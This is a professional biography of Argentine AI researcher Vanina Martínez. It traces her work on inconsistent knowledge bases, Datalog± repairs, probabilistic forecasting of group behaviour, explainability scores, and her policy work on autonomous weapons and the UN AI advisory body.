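# Vanina Martínez: a professional biography

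## Studies in Bahía Blanca and Maryland, 2001–2011

María Vanina Martínez Posse is an Argentine computer scientist who studies how machines can reason with contradictory and uncertain information. She is a tenured scientist at IIIA-CSIC, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Spanish National Research Council in Barcelona. She has also written on autonomous weapons, and she sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI from October 2023. The press calls her Vanina Martínez, she signs her papers Maria Vanina Martinez, and she appears as Martinez Posse at the UN.

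### Knowledge bases and contradiction

Her field is knowledge representation and reasoning, the branch of AI in which programs store facts and rules in a formal language and draw conclusions from them by logic or probability. A collection of these facts and rules that a program uses to answer questions is called a knowledge base. A company's staff database is a simple example, with rows that hold facts ("John earns 70,000") and constraints that act as rules ("each employee has one salary").

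Large knowledge bases usually end up containing contradictions, because merged sources can disagree even when each is consistent, and programs that extract facts from text make mistakes. In classical logic, a single contradiction makes it possible to prove any sentence. Suppose a knowledge base contains both "John earns 70,000" and its denial. The first implies "John earns 70,000 or Mary is a pilot", because an "or" statement is true whenever at least one of its halves is. The denial rules out the first half, which leaves "Mary is a pilot". The same steps would prove any other sentence in its place. An ordinary database doesn't make such derivations. If it holds two salaries for John, it returns both, and the reader has to resolve the conflict.

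Inconsistency management is the study of how to get sensible answers from such data. One approach is to discard some of the facts or rules until the rest agree. Another is to keep the contradiction but change the logic, so that "Mary is a pilot" no longer follows. Martínez started in a third, argumentation, in which programs construct reasons for and against a conclusion and work out which reasons defeat which.

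### Bahía Blanca

She took her first degree at the Universidad Nacional del Sur (UNS), a public university in Bahía Blanca, Argentina. She was already teaching there as a student assistant in the second half of 2001, and *Curriculum Vitae* (Martinez, 2016) lists posts up to 2005 in courses on algorithms, logic, databases and programming languages. From August 2002 to August 2005 she belonged to LIDIA, the university's artificial intelligence research laboratory. She graduated in 2005 with an average of 9.50 out of 10, and the university gave her a grant for new graduates starting in research.

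Sonia Rueda supervised Martínez's degree thesis, "Communication among BDI Agents: A Proposal for bearing Argumentation-based Negotiation". A BDI agent is a program designed with separate beliefs (what it holds to be true), desires (the goals it might pursue) and intentions (the goals it has committed to). In the simplest kind of negotiation, such agents exchange offers and counter-offers until they agree or give up. Argumentation-based negotiation lets them exchange reasons too. For example, one agent might ask for a delivery van at nine o'clock, and a second might refuse because it needs the van to reach a customer. If the first can show that the customer has cancelled, the second no longer has that reason to refuse, and they may reach a deal that no better offer would have produced. In 2005, Rueda and Martínez published a journal article and several conference papers on how such agents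 deliberate and communicate.

### Maryland and the choice of policy

In October 2005 Martínez joined the Laboratory for Computational Cultural Dynamics at the University of Maryland, College Park, before formally beginning her doctorate. V.S. Subrahmanian, who works on databases and probabilistic logic, became her adviser. She was a graduate research assistant from August 2006 to August 2011, and earned a master's degree in 2008 and a PhD in 2011, both in computer science. The department awarded her scholarships for 2006–07 and 2007–08. It also gave her its Gannon award, a prize for two first-year doctoral students a year, for summer research in 2007 on predicting an opponent's most probable actions.

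Her doctoral thesis, *Personalizable Knowledge Integration* (Martinez 2011), concerned data that conflict or have gaps. She objected to the assumption, which she found in almost all earlier work, that each inconsistency has one correct resolution that the database designer can build in beforehand. People who work with the data often know things that a designer at a software company does not, such as how astronomers collected their measurements or what a health official risks by acting on a wrong figure. She therefore proposed that users choose the policy by which the system settles conflicts. She had introduced the idea with Subrahmanian and three other co-authors in "Inconsistency Management Policies", a 2008 conference paper that became a chapter of the thesis.

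The chapter's running example is a table of employees. Sources 1 and 3 put John's salary at 70,000 and source 2 puts it at 80,000, although the database has a rule that a name determines a salary. Mary earns 90,000, and nobody disputes it. Suppose a user knows that source 1 is more recent than source 2. The answer to a plain question, such as who earns more than 75,000, then depends on the policy:

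| Policy | John's salary | Who earns more than 75,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest | 70,000 | Mary |
| Keep the highest | 80,000 | John and Mary |
| Keep both | 70,000 and 80,000 | John and Mary, though John also appears among those who earn less |

People need different policies for different purposes. A lender might take the lowest figure for safety, and a tax officer the highest. Somebody who needs an estimate could average the reports or weight them by how much they trust each source. A scientist might discard everything about John as contaminated. By her account, earlier methods could handle the lowest and the highest figure but none of the other options. Leaving the conflict unresolved can also be useful, since contradictory tax records can be evidence of fraud and contradictory position reports can reveal a broken sensor.

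Martínez pointed out that the lender and the tax officer are not trying to find out what John really earns. The drawback of the approach is that two people can ask the same question of the same table and get different answers, and both may be false. She argued that a rule hidden inside the software is worse because it makes the same kind of choice without the user's knowledge.

A policy is a function that turns one table into another and obeys four axioms. It must leave alone every row that is not in a conflict. Any new row must match a row from the original conflict in all columns that the rules do not mention. The policy may not increase the number of conflicts or the number of rows. Conflicts are counted in "culprits", which are minimal sets of rows that break a rule. John's data contain two culprits, since the row from source 2 clashes once with source 1 and once with source 3. In general,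 if C₁ rows carry one value, C₂ rows another, and so on, the number of culprits is the sum of the products CᵢCⱼ over all pairs of different values. Here that is 2 × 1 = 2. Overwriting one value with another removes the product for that pair, and the thesis uses this to prove that such policies never increase the number of conflicts.

Within those limits the thesis defines three families of policy:

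- Tuple-based policies keep some of the conflicting rows and delete the rest. They can lose information that nobody disputed: deleting the row from source 3 also deletes the tax bracket that only source 3 reported.
- Value-based policies keep the rows and overwrite the disputed figure with another figure from the same conflict.
- Interval-based policies allow any figure between the lowest and the highest. The plain average of the three reports is about 73,330. If the user gives the sources reliabilities of 1, 3 and 2, the weighted average is 75,000.

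When a table has several rules, the order in which the system applies the policies can change the result. Suppose each name must also have a single tax bracket, and the user prefers rows with the highest salary and the lowest bracket. Settling salaries first leaves John with 80,000 and bracket 20, while settling brackets first leaves him with 70,000 and bracket 15. A cautious user could accept only the rows that survive under every permitted order, which here leaves only Mary's. The thesis proves that checking whether a row survives every permitted order is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty goes away if the number of columns has a fixed limit.

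The proposal also had to run at a reasonable speed on large tables. To achieve this, Martinez, Parisi and colleagues (2010) developed a "cluster table" in *Efficient Policy-Based Inconsistency Management in Relational Knowledge Bases*. This index keeps track of which rows conflict, so the system does not have to search for them each time a user applies a policy.

Other chapters apply the principle to related problems. In one, users decide how to fill in missing values, for example by extrapolating an employee's salary from other years or by using the salary of a colleague in the same department and grade. Another deals with news reports, where it may be unclear whether two articles describe the same event. A third extends the treatment of contradictions from tables to a wide class of logics, including logics of time, space and probability. The thesis treats repairs, the minimally altered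 consistent versions of a knowledge base, as one special case of what a user might choose. Repairs later became central to her research. In July 2011 she attended the doctoral consortium of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Barcelona on a grant from the US National Science Foundation. Her paper for the conference, *Contributions to Personalizable Knowledge Integration*, restates the main argument that how a system manages inconsistent data should depend on the context and on the user.

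### Forecasting the behaviour of groups

Alongside the work on databases, Martínez helped build systems that forecast what armed and political groups would do. The first was SOMA (Stochastic Opponent Modeling Agents), whose rules each give a probability range for an action under stated conditions. *SOMA Models of the Behaviors of Stakeholders in the Afghan Drug Economy* (Sliva, Martinez and colleagues, 2007) applied it to farmers, landowners, religious leaders and warlords near the border with Pakistan. One sample rule gives a probability of 0.9 to 1 that a warlord buys war materials if he needs to show strength. Another gives a probability of 0.75 to 0.9 that he supports a religious regime if he can profit from an alliance with its leader.

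To make a forecast, the program lists every possible combination of actions and treats the probability of each combination as an unknown. The rules become linear constraints on these unknowns, which must add up to 1. The program then computes the lowest probability the constraints permit for each combination and picks the combination with the highest minimum. If a warlord meets the conditions of both sample rules, the probability that he does both things is at least 0.75 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.65. The other three combinations, in which he does only one or neither, could each have probability zero, so the program forecasts that he will do both. The method gives ranges rather than exact probabilities because it does not assume that the two actions are independent.

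Each additional action doubles the number of combinations, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. Sliva and her co-authors turned to approximations that examine only a sample of the combinations. A related 2007 article by Martínez and five co-authors has estimation for 10^30,000 "worlds" in its title, roughly the number of combinations that 100,000 possible actions generate.

Rules of this kind can come from experts or from data. Mannes, Michael and colleagues, also in the Maryland group, derived them from data on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party. In *Stochastic Opponent Modeling Agents*, they had a program search yearly records from 1982 to 2004 for conditions under which an action was markedly more common than otherwise. The program produced more than 14,000 rules. Under one of them, Hezbollah had a 51 to 55 per cent probability of kidnapping in years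 when it sought outside support and did not promote democracy. Because so many rules rest on only 23 years of observations, some of the patterns are likely to be coincidences.

*CONVEX* (Martinez, Simari and colleagues, 2008) made forecasts without rules. It described a group's situation at a given time by one list of numbers, the context vector, and its actions by another, the action vector. One family of its algorithms finds the past context vectors closest to the new one and predicts from what the group did then. The paper reported accuracy of "well over 95-percent" on real-world data and much higher speed than earlier methods.

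The significance of that figure depends on how much the groups changed. *Forecasting Group-Level Actions Using Similarity Measures* (Simari, Earp and colleagues, 2013), a later chapter that Martínez co-wrote, describes the sort of data that suits the method: yearly records from 1980 to 2004 for 118 organisations in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific, with about 175 variables, of which about 43 record actions. If a group changes little from year to year, a forecast of "no change" will also be right most of the time. Predicting a break with past behaviour is harder, and the four people who developed CONVEX took up that task in 2009 with another system, CAPE.

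The group also built a website for analysts. *The SOMA Terror Organization Portal (STOP)* (Sliva, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2008), which Martínez also co-wrote, describes it as a single point of access to data on terror groups worldwide. The portal combined an extraction engine, a forecasting engine and a social network where analysts could find others doing similar work and share findings. Computerworld, IT Week, UPI and Network World had covered it by the end of January 2008, according to the University of Maryland's *SOMA Terror Organization Portal (STOP) featured in several news media* (2008).

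US military research offices funded much of this work, including both forecasting and database research. Martinez (2014), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists three projects on which she was a research assistant during the Maryland years. The largest was CARA, the Cognitive Architecture for Reasoning about Adversaries, which Dana Nau led from May 2006 to April 2011 with US$5,805,232 from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The same office paid US$436,753 for a project to scale up SOMA in 2009–10. The Office of Naval Research gave US$100,000 in 2009 for work on inconsistent and incomplete data. Subrahmanian led both smaller projects.

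## Research posts and honours: Oxford, Argentina and Barcelona, 2011–2026

### Oxford

In October 2011, two months after her research post at Maryland ended, Martínez became a postdoctoral research assistant in the Information Systems Group of Oxford's computer science department. Her supervisors were Georg Gottlob, a database theorist, and Thomas Lukasiewicz, who works on logic and probability in AI. The European Research Council and Google paid for the post. She also worked on two projects led by Lukasiewicz about answering questions from uncertain web data. Google Research gave US$80,000 for one of them in 2011–12. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave £813,812 for the other, PrOQAW, which ran from April 2012 to October 2015. Her February 2016 CV lists more than 25 papers with Lukasiewicz and Gerardo Simari, a co-author since Maryland, though several are workshop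 and journal versions of the same work.

She taught the graduate course "Theory of Data and Knowledge Bases", as an assistant in 2012 and as a class tutor in the next two years. She co-founded the Oxford Women in Computer Science Society and was its secretary in the summer and autumn of 2013. The society runs weekly informal meetings, technical seminars by prominent women in the field and careers events with companies. She gave a talk on machine intelligence at Oxford outreach events in 2012 and 2013. The second event was a "Women in Science" programme at Jesus College.

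### Datalog± and repairs

Most of her Oxford papers concern Datalog±, a family of rule languages based on Datalog, an older database language whose rules derive new facts from stored ones. For example, a rule can derive "Luis reports to Ana" from "Ana manages Luis". Datalog rules can only draw conclusions about people and things already named in the data. The "plus" in Datalog± removes that limit, so a rule can express that every employee works in some department, even if nobody has recorded which one. It also adds rules that forbid certain combinations of facts or require two values to be equal.

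The "minus" stands for restrictions on the rules, which are needed because unnamed things can multiply without end. For example, if every employee has a mentor who is also an employee, then Ana, an employee, has an unnamed mentor, who also has a mentor, and so on for ever. Without restrictions on the rules, no algorithm can answer every question correctly.

One common restriction requires each rule to be "guarded", meaning that one of its conditions contains all the variables that appear in any of them. "If x supervises y and y is a manager, then x is a senior manager" is guarded, since "x supervises y" contains both variables. "If x works in department d and z heads d, then x reports to z" is not, since no condition contains x, d and z together. Guarded rules can still produce endless derivations, but these grow in a regular, tree-like pattern, and a finite part of the tree is enough to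 answer any given question. "Linear" rules, a stricter kind, have only one condition each.

These languages still follow classical logic, so one contradiction makes every sentence provable. At Maryland, Martínez had let users choose a policy for settling conflicts. The Oxford work mostly used repairs, which don't require that choice. A repair is a version of the knowledge base that keeps all the rules and deletes facts so that no rule is broken, but restoring any deleted fact would break one.

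Suppose one fact puts Ana in Sales, another puts her in Legal, and a rule allows each person one department. Deleting either fact is enough, so there are two repairs. Deleting both would remove more than necessary. A safe answer, which researchers call a "consistent answer", is one that holds in every repair. Suppose also that employees in both departments hold a building pass:

| Statement | If the Sales fact stays | If the Legal fact stays | Safe answer? |
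|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is in Sales | Yes | No | No |
| Ana is in Legal | No | Yes | No |
| Ana has a department | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana holds a building pass | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Safe answers are cautious, but they can be wrong if the data is wrong. If Ana has left the company and both records are out of date, "Ana has a department" is still a safe answer. The method finds what follows from every way of resolving the conflict, assuming that the rules are right and that no more facts are wrong than the contradictions require.

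### The cost of safe answers

If 30 people each have two conflicting departments, there are 2³⁰ repairs, more than a billion. A program can often avoid listing them all, since a question about Ana alone depends only on Ana's records. Other questions involve many conflicts, and much of the group's work was on how hard these are to answer.

For guarded rules, deciding whether an answer is safe is coNP-complete in the size of the data when the rules and the question are fixed. This means that a single repair is enough to prove that an answer is not safe, and a program can check that repair quickly, but finding it can be very hard.

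To see why, suppose the records put each person in several departments, and somebody asks whether any department contains both a lawyer and an engineer. "Yes" is a safe answer unless some repair keeps the two professions apart. Finding such a repair means reserving each department for lawyers or for engineers, so that every lawyer and every engineer has a recorded department reserved for their profession. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. The choice made for each department is a true-or-false value, and each person is a condition. Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

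"From Classical to Consistent Query Answering under Existential Rules", a 2015 paper with Lukasiewicz, Simari and Andreas Pieris, related the complexity of finding safe answers to that of finding ordinary ones across many families of rules. When the rules and the question can grow along with the data, ordinary question answering under guarded rules is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential. Finding safe answers is in the same class, because a program can go through the repairs one at a time and their number is only singly exponential. When the rules are fixed, ordinary answers take only polynomial time, and contradictions make the problem harder.

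One alternative, the "intersection" approach, takes less computation and keeps only the facts that appear in every repair. "Inconsistency-Tolerant Query Rewriting for Linear Datalog±" (2012) showed that, for linear rules, a program can turn a question of this kind into an ordinary database query, which standard database software can answer without computing any repairs. But the approach loses useful answers. Neither of Ana's department records is in both repairs, so the program drops both and can no longer infer that she has a department.

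In "Inconsistency Handling in Datalog± Ontologies", also from 2012, Lukasiewicz, Martínez and Simari proposed "lazy answers" as a compromise. The user sets a budget k. For each cluster of connected conflicts, the program tries every minimal set of at most k deletions that restores consistency. If no such set exists, it deletes the whole cluster. With k = 0, Ana loses both records, as in the intersection approach. With k = 1, the program tries deleting each record separately, and "Ana has a department" holds either way. An employee with three conflicting departments needs a budget of 2 for the same result.

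A small budget also favours whichever side of a conflict has more facts. Suppose one record has Ana on leave in March, two others have her at meetings that month, and a rule forbids attending meetings while on leave. One repair keeps the leave record and the other keeps both meeting records. With k = 1, the program can delete the leave record but not both meeting records, so it returns the answer that she attended the meetings. This answer isn't safe, because it fails in the repair that keeps the leave record. It may still be a reasonable guess if errors are rare and independent, but a poor one if both meeting records came from the same faulty calendar.

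### Probabilities and preferences

Repairs treat all facts alike, although people often know that some sources are better than others. "Query Answering Under Uncertainty in Datalog± Ontologies", a 2013 journal article with Gottlob, Lukasiewicz and Simari, attached facts and rules to uncertain events whose probabilities come from a separate model. A related 2012 paper combined probabilities with safe answers.

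Suppose the Sales record counts only if the payroll system is reliable, which has probability 0.7, and the Legal record only if the personnel system is reliable, which has probability 0.6. If the two are independent, there are four cases:

| Reliable systems | Probability | Is "Ana is in Sales" safe? | Is "Ana has a department" safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.42 | No | Yes |
| Payroll only | 0.28 | Yes | Yes |
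| Personnel only | 0.18 | No | Yes |
| Neither | 0.12 | No | No |

The probability that "Ana is in Sales" is a safe answer is therefore 0.28, and for "Ana has a department" it is 0.42 + 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.88. The 0.28 is not the probability that Ana really works in Sales, because the records clash even when both systems are reliable, and the method counts that case as no answer. In practice the events may depend on each other, for instance because both systems copy from the same source, and the probabilistic model can represent that too.

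Other papers dealt with questions that have too many correct answers, such as a search for a hotel in Rome, where the user wants only the best few. From 2013 the group added preferences to Datalog±, so that a program could rank its answers or return only those for which the user has no preferred alternative. If the data are also uncertain, the hotel a user likes best may be the least likely to have a room, so the program needs a way to combine the ranking by preference with the ranking by probability.

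In papers of 2013 and 2014, the Oxford team also addressed the difficulty of combining the preferences of a group of users. If one person ranks three outings as museum, park, cinema, a second as park, cinema, museum, and a third as cinema, museum, park, then a majority prefers the museum to the park, the park to the cinema and the cinema to the museum. Majority voting then gives no best answer, so the system needs another way to combine the rankings. Later papers with Tommaso Di Noia and others covered conditional preferences, such as liking the train for short journeys and the plane for long ones.

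### Return to Bahía Blanca

In 2014 Martínez returned to Argentina as an assistant researcher, the first grade for career scientists at CONICET. This is the national research council, which employs scientists and places them in institutes and universities. According to her CV of November 2014, the Oxford post ended and the CONICET post began in September, but her CV of February 2016 lists July for the end of the first and August for the start of the second. The council appears to have approved her appointment in 2013, while she was still in Oxford, judging by the number of the resolution, 2139/13.

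CONICET placed her at the computer science institute that it runs jointly with UNS, and she rejoined LIDIA, the laboratory where she had started as a student. In 2015 she taught courses on computability, logic, artificial intelligence and formal methods for software. That October she became an adjunct professor, which in Argentina is a regular professorial rank below associate professor, with the lightest standard teaching load. She was also co-supervising two master's theses that had begun in October 2013, one on argumentation schemes and critical thinking in AI and one on reasoning that tolerates inconsistency.

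The move brought her back to argumentation, the subject of her first degree thesis. In a 2014 paper with Cristhian Deagustini, Marcelo Falappa and Guillermo Simari, she applied it to contradictory Datalog± knowledge bases. Their approach lets the program accept the stronger of two conflicting claims, whereas the safe-answer method would withhold both.

The same four people also studied cases where the problem lies in the rules themselves. Suppose one rule says that every intern is an employee and another says that no intern is. Both rules can hold only if there are no interns, so any record of an intern creates a contradiction. Since repairs can delete facts but not rules, every repair deletes every record of an intern, and the system behaves as if the company had none. Researchers call this problem incoherence, and a 2015 workshop paper examined how it affects methods for tolerating contradictions.

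### Buenos Aires and Barcelona

Martínez next became an associate professor in the computer science department of the Universidad de Buenos Aires (UBA), according to *Vanina Martínez*, a speaker biography from Inter-American Dialogue, a policy institute in Washington. She was appointed after February 2016, when her CV listed only the posts in Bahía Blanca, and had moved to Barcelona by October 2023.

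She joined IIIA-CSIC as a Ramón y Cajal fellow. The Spanish government's Ramón y Cajal programme funds five-year contracts for researchers with postdoctoral experience, at universities and research centres that are expected to offer a route to a permanent job. She became a tenured scientist in 2023, according to a biography in *Responsible by Design* (2025), published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. The UN still described her as a fellow when it announced her appointment to its AI advisory body that October. Either she received tenure later that year, or the UN was using an earlier job title.

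Her post is in the institute's Logic and Reasoning department. Her staff page, *Maria Vanina Martinez*, lists her interests as how knowledge changes, how to manage inconsistent and uncertain information, and the ethical and social effects of AI.

Her more recent papers apply repairs to data-graphs, which are databases made of points joined by labelled links, with a value stored at each point. Constraints on a data-graph can concern whole paths. For example, one might require that anyone who approves a payment be connected to the finance director through a chain of managers. If the chain has a gap, deleting the approval gives a "subset repair" and adding the missing link gives a "superset repair".

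With Santiago Cifuentes, Nina Pardal and other co-authors, Martínez studied how hard it is to compute such repairs. This can be done in polynomial time when the constraints use no negation, but the problem is intractable for the full constraint language. The group then studied preferred repairs, which rank some changes above others. One criterion gives each piece of the graph a weight, so that a program can remove an unverified link before a verified one. In most cases, adding preferences does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. Preferences also restore some of the control that users had in her Maryland thesis, by letting them say which repair is best.

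She has also worked on explaining machine-learning models. A SHAP score measures how much one feature of a case, such as an applicant's income, contributed to a model's prediction. To calculate it, one starts from the average prediction over a population, reveals the features of the case one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. The score therefore depends on assumptions about the population.

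Take a model that approves a loan only if the applicant has a steady job and no debts, and an applicant who has both advantages. Suppose that 50 per cent of people have steady jobs, 80 per cent have no debts, and the two are independent. The average approval rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Learning first that the applicant has a steady job raises it to 0.8, a gain of 0.4. Learning it second, after the lack of debts, raises it from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. The score for the job is the average of the two gains, 0.45, and the same calculation gives 0.15 for the lack of debts. If 90 per cent of people have steady jobs, however, the scores become 0.09 and 0.19:

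| Share of people with steady jobs | Score for the steady job | Score for having no debts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The model and the applicant are the same in both rows, but a different feature matters more in each. Since nobody knows the true population exactly, Martínez, Cifuentes, Pardal, Leopoldo Bertossi and two other co-authors proposed in 2024 to consider a region of plausible populations and report the lowest and highest score each feature can have. If the ranges of two features overlap, as they do here, which one matters more may depend on the population chosen. The group proved that finding these extremes is NP-complete in general, so computing exact ranges can require a lot of computation for models with many features.

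### Honours

The International Web Rule Symposium, a conference on rule languages, gave its 2015 best paper award to "Existential Rules and Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Ontological Data Exchange", by Lukasiewicz, Martínez, Livia Predoiu and Simari. Data exchange means translating records from one organisation's format into another's. The paper deals with cases where the correct translation is uncertain, and represents that uncertainty with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which. According to Martínez, the conference's programme committee chose the winner.

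In 2018 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* named her one of "AI's 10 to Watch", its biennial list of early-career researchers. The magazine had invited nominations worldwide in 2017, and members of its editorial and advisory boards voted on a shortlist. They considered reputation, impact, expert endorsement and diversity, according to IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE Intelligent Systems Magazine's "AI's 10 To Watch" Honors Artificial Intelligence Leaders* (2018). The citation lists Martínez's work on automated reasoning over uncertain knowledge bases, personalised ways to combine inconsistent and incomplete data, and methods for managing inconsistency in databases and logic, so it covers both the Maryland thesis and the Oxford papers. Nominees with doctorates were supposed to have received them in the previous five years, but Martínez had received hers in 2011, so the committee seems to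 have applied the limit flexibly.

Argentina's National Academy of Exact, Physical and Natural Sciences gave her its 2021 Stimulus Award in engineering sciences, a prize for younger researchers. In 2023 she received another Argentine honour, a Konex Award in science and technology. HCSS and the Inter-American Dialogue list both awards in nearly identical words, so their biographies probably share a source.

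The Konex Foundation, a private Argentine foundation, honours a different area of national life each year and returns to science and technology once a decade. For the 2023 awards, a jury of 20 chose 100 people for their work in 2013–2022, five in each of 20 categories, according to *Konex Awards*, an announcement about another winner by CIBION, a CONICET research centre. The physicist Juan Martín Maldacena was one of the jury's three chairs. The winners received their merit diplomas on 12 September 2023 at UBA's law faculty, according to the Konex Foundation's *Konex Awards*. The discipline closest to Martínez's research that year was "Information Sciences and Artificial Intelligence".

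## Work on AI policy: Argentina, the United Nations and military AI

### Autonomous weapons

While at UBA, Martínez began speaking publicly against weapons that select their own targets. She set out her position in an article with Ricardo Rodríguez, a UBA computer scientist who had helped run the 2015 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. Thousands of AI researchers had backed an open letter against such weapons at that conference. The undated article is from June 2018 or later, because it lists the AI principles Google published that month. Its organisers were SEHLAC, a Latin American network concerned with armed violence, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, so Martínez and Rodríguez probably wrote it for an event.

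In *La I.A., la nueva carrera armamentista y el rol de los científicos* ("AI, the new arms race and the role of scientists"), Martínez and Rodríguez define an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting a target includes searching for it, identifying it and locating it. Guided missiles and remotely piloted drones don't count, because people make every decision to attack. Engineers could add autonomy to any conventional weapon. The systems of the time were autonomous only in single tasks, such as driving. Martínez and Rodríguez worried about weapons that would coordinate many tasks to reach a goal and would learn from their surroundings, which would make them harder to predict.

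They expected these weapons to become possible within decades and wanted states to ban them before anyone could build them. They cited as a precedent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep the right to nuclear weapons because they had tested them before signing. An early ban would leave no state in that position. They proposed a treaty of "non-development" and an international AI agency under the UN to enforce it.

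Enforcement would be harder than with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count warheads and track uranium, but a software update might be enough to make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, and the drone would look the same afterwards.

Martínez and Rodríguez also doubted that such weapons could comply with the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, and forbid attacks whose harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. They asked how anyone could program either judgement for a war zone, and who would answer for a mistake: the commander, the operator who activated the weapon or the programmer.

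They gave scientists a particular responsibility, to avoid repeating what they saw as the error made with atomic energy. They wrote that scientists should warn the public and explain what the technology can and can't do, since political debates tend either to play down the danger or to treat disaster as inevitable. Scientists should also study how to build ethical limits into AI systems, and universities should teach ethics to the people who will develop them. The article is favourable to the Google employees who asked their company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon drone programme. But its eight proposals don't include a call for scientists to refuse military money, which had paid for much of Martínez's own research in Maryland.

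The last part of the article is about civilian software, which some researchers considered the more urgent problem. One example is a 1991 study of 987 deaths, which found that left-handed people died nine years younger than right-handed people. The sample was misleading, and the usual explanation is that parents and teachers had made many older left-handers switch hands, so the remaining left-handers were younger on average. An insurer that used these figures in a program would overcharge left-handers. Martínez and Rodríguez did not think publishing the code would solve such problems, because many systems are too complex to check that way. They preferred systems that give reasons for their decisions. Martínez's later work on SHAP scores is also about explaining a model's predictions.

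In February 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held its second global meeting in Buenos Aires, with more than 80 campaigners from 35 countries. Martínez spoke at the opening press conference alongside Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. The speakers appealed to Argentina's new government and others in Latin America to help start negotiations on a ban, according to the campaign's *Global meeting in Buenos Aires* (2020).

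By then Martínez thought the weapons were much closer. Notife's *Buenos Aires* (2020) reported her saying that manufacturers could already build them with the money and computing tools available. The change may partly reflect a different definition of the weapons. The campaign was concerned with any weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. That would include a weapon that fires at whatever matches a stored profile, which is much easier to build than one that learns and coordinates many tasks.

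She also dismissed the comparison with the *Terminator* films, saying that machines would never become conscious and act on their own goals. She worried about ordinary software, which attackers can hack and programmers can get wrong. She added that free AI code made such weapons possible without large investments. Her prediction combines consciousness with independent goals, but a program doesn't have to be conscious to pursue a goal its makers never intended.

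### The UN Advisory Body on AI

Martínez wrote a chapter on scientific development, AI and politics for ICaP's *Inteligencia artificial y política* (2022), a book in a series from Argentina's Chamber of Deputies. She also worked at Fundación Sadosky, a foundation that connects computing researchers with industry. The economist Sofía Scasserra mentioned this work, without giving Martínez's job title or dates, in an interview published in December 2023 in *Debates globales en Inteligencia Artificial y el rol de Argentina* (Porta, Scasserra and Sforzin, 2023).

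Scasserra brought it up because the UN had just chosen Martínez as an adviser. Secretary-General António Guterres announced the UN Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, and only Martínez appears under Argentina. The other Latin Americans were Estela Aranha of Brazil and Jimena Viveros of Mexico. The members included government officials, academics and executives from Google, Microsoft, Sony and OpenAI.

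Portal Político reported in *La ONU da primer paso en la gobernanza universal de la IA* that about 1,800 people had responded to an open call and that the first meeting was due the day after the announcement. HCSS dates Martínez's membership from November, which is probably an approximation. Scasserra spoke of 34 experts from 34 countries, but Guterres put the number of countries at 33, so she may have confused it with the number of members.

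The body's task was to advise on the risks and opportunities of AI and on how countries could govern it together. It had no power to write rules or to make any government or company follow its advice.

Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. It describes gaps in representation (many countries have no say in the main AI initiatives), in coordination between institutions, and in turning commitments into action. To fill them, the members proposed an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and an exchange for technical standards. They also proposed a network to train people, a framework for sharing data, an AI office in the UN Secretariat, and a global fund for countries that lack the computing power and skills to develop AI themselves.

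The members expressed broad agreement with the report, but none had to endorse every point, so it isn't a guide to Martínez's own opinions. She and Rodríguez had asked for an international AI agency to enforce a weapons treaty, but the report stopped short of proposing one. The United Nations' *Gobernanza de la IA en beneficio de la Humanidad*, the Spanish edition of the report, discusses an international AI agency under a heading that ends in a question mark, while it lists the office in the Secretariat among its proposals.

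The proposal for a scientific panel had the clearest result. Governments adopted it in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology reached at a UN summit in September 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Minkara (2026), of the UN's Washington information centre, calls the direct product of the Advisory Body's recommendation. The Assembly appointed 40 members to three-year terms on 12 February 2026. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there had been more than 2,600 candidates.

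The appointments were not unanimous. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly heard an objection that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The job of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to assess research on AI each year, and it has no regulatory power. The journalist Maria Ressa is one of its chairs. The panel issued its first findings in its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026.

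The Inter-American Dialogue, which hosted Martínez at an online event on AI and the rule of law, lists her in an undated biography as a former member of the Advisory Body. The biography doesn't mention the scientific panel.

### Military AI

By December 2024 Martínez was also advising GC REAIM, the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. The Dutch government launched the commission in 2023 at a summit in The Hague, and HCSS runs its secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it, and its 17 commissioners included the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. Martínez was one of 31 members of the Expert Advisory Group. Four other members of the UN Advisory Body took part: Viveros and Yi Zeng as commissioners, and Arisa Ema and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem as experts.

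Martínez was an expert rather than a commissioner, which affects how much of the final report to credit to her. The chair and commissioners took sole responsibility for its conclusions, although they drew on the experts' advice and policy notes. They thanked three experts, not including Martínez, for sustained work on the drafts.

She is a named author of one of the policy notes, published in April 2025. *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding* (Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez, 2025) argued that regulators need precise, shared definitions. If a treaty banned AI systems that behave in a certain way, but defined AI as software that learns from data, a system that follows rules written by a human expert would escape the ban even if it did exactly the same thing. A ban that covered only behaviour explicitly programmed into a system would miss a drone swarm in which each drone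 follows simple rules but the swarm as a whole does something nobody programmed.

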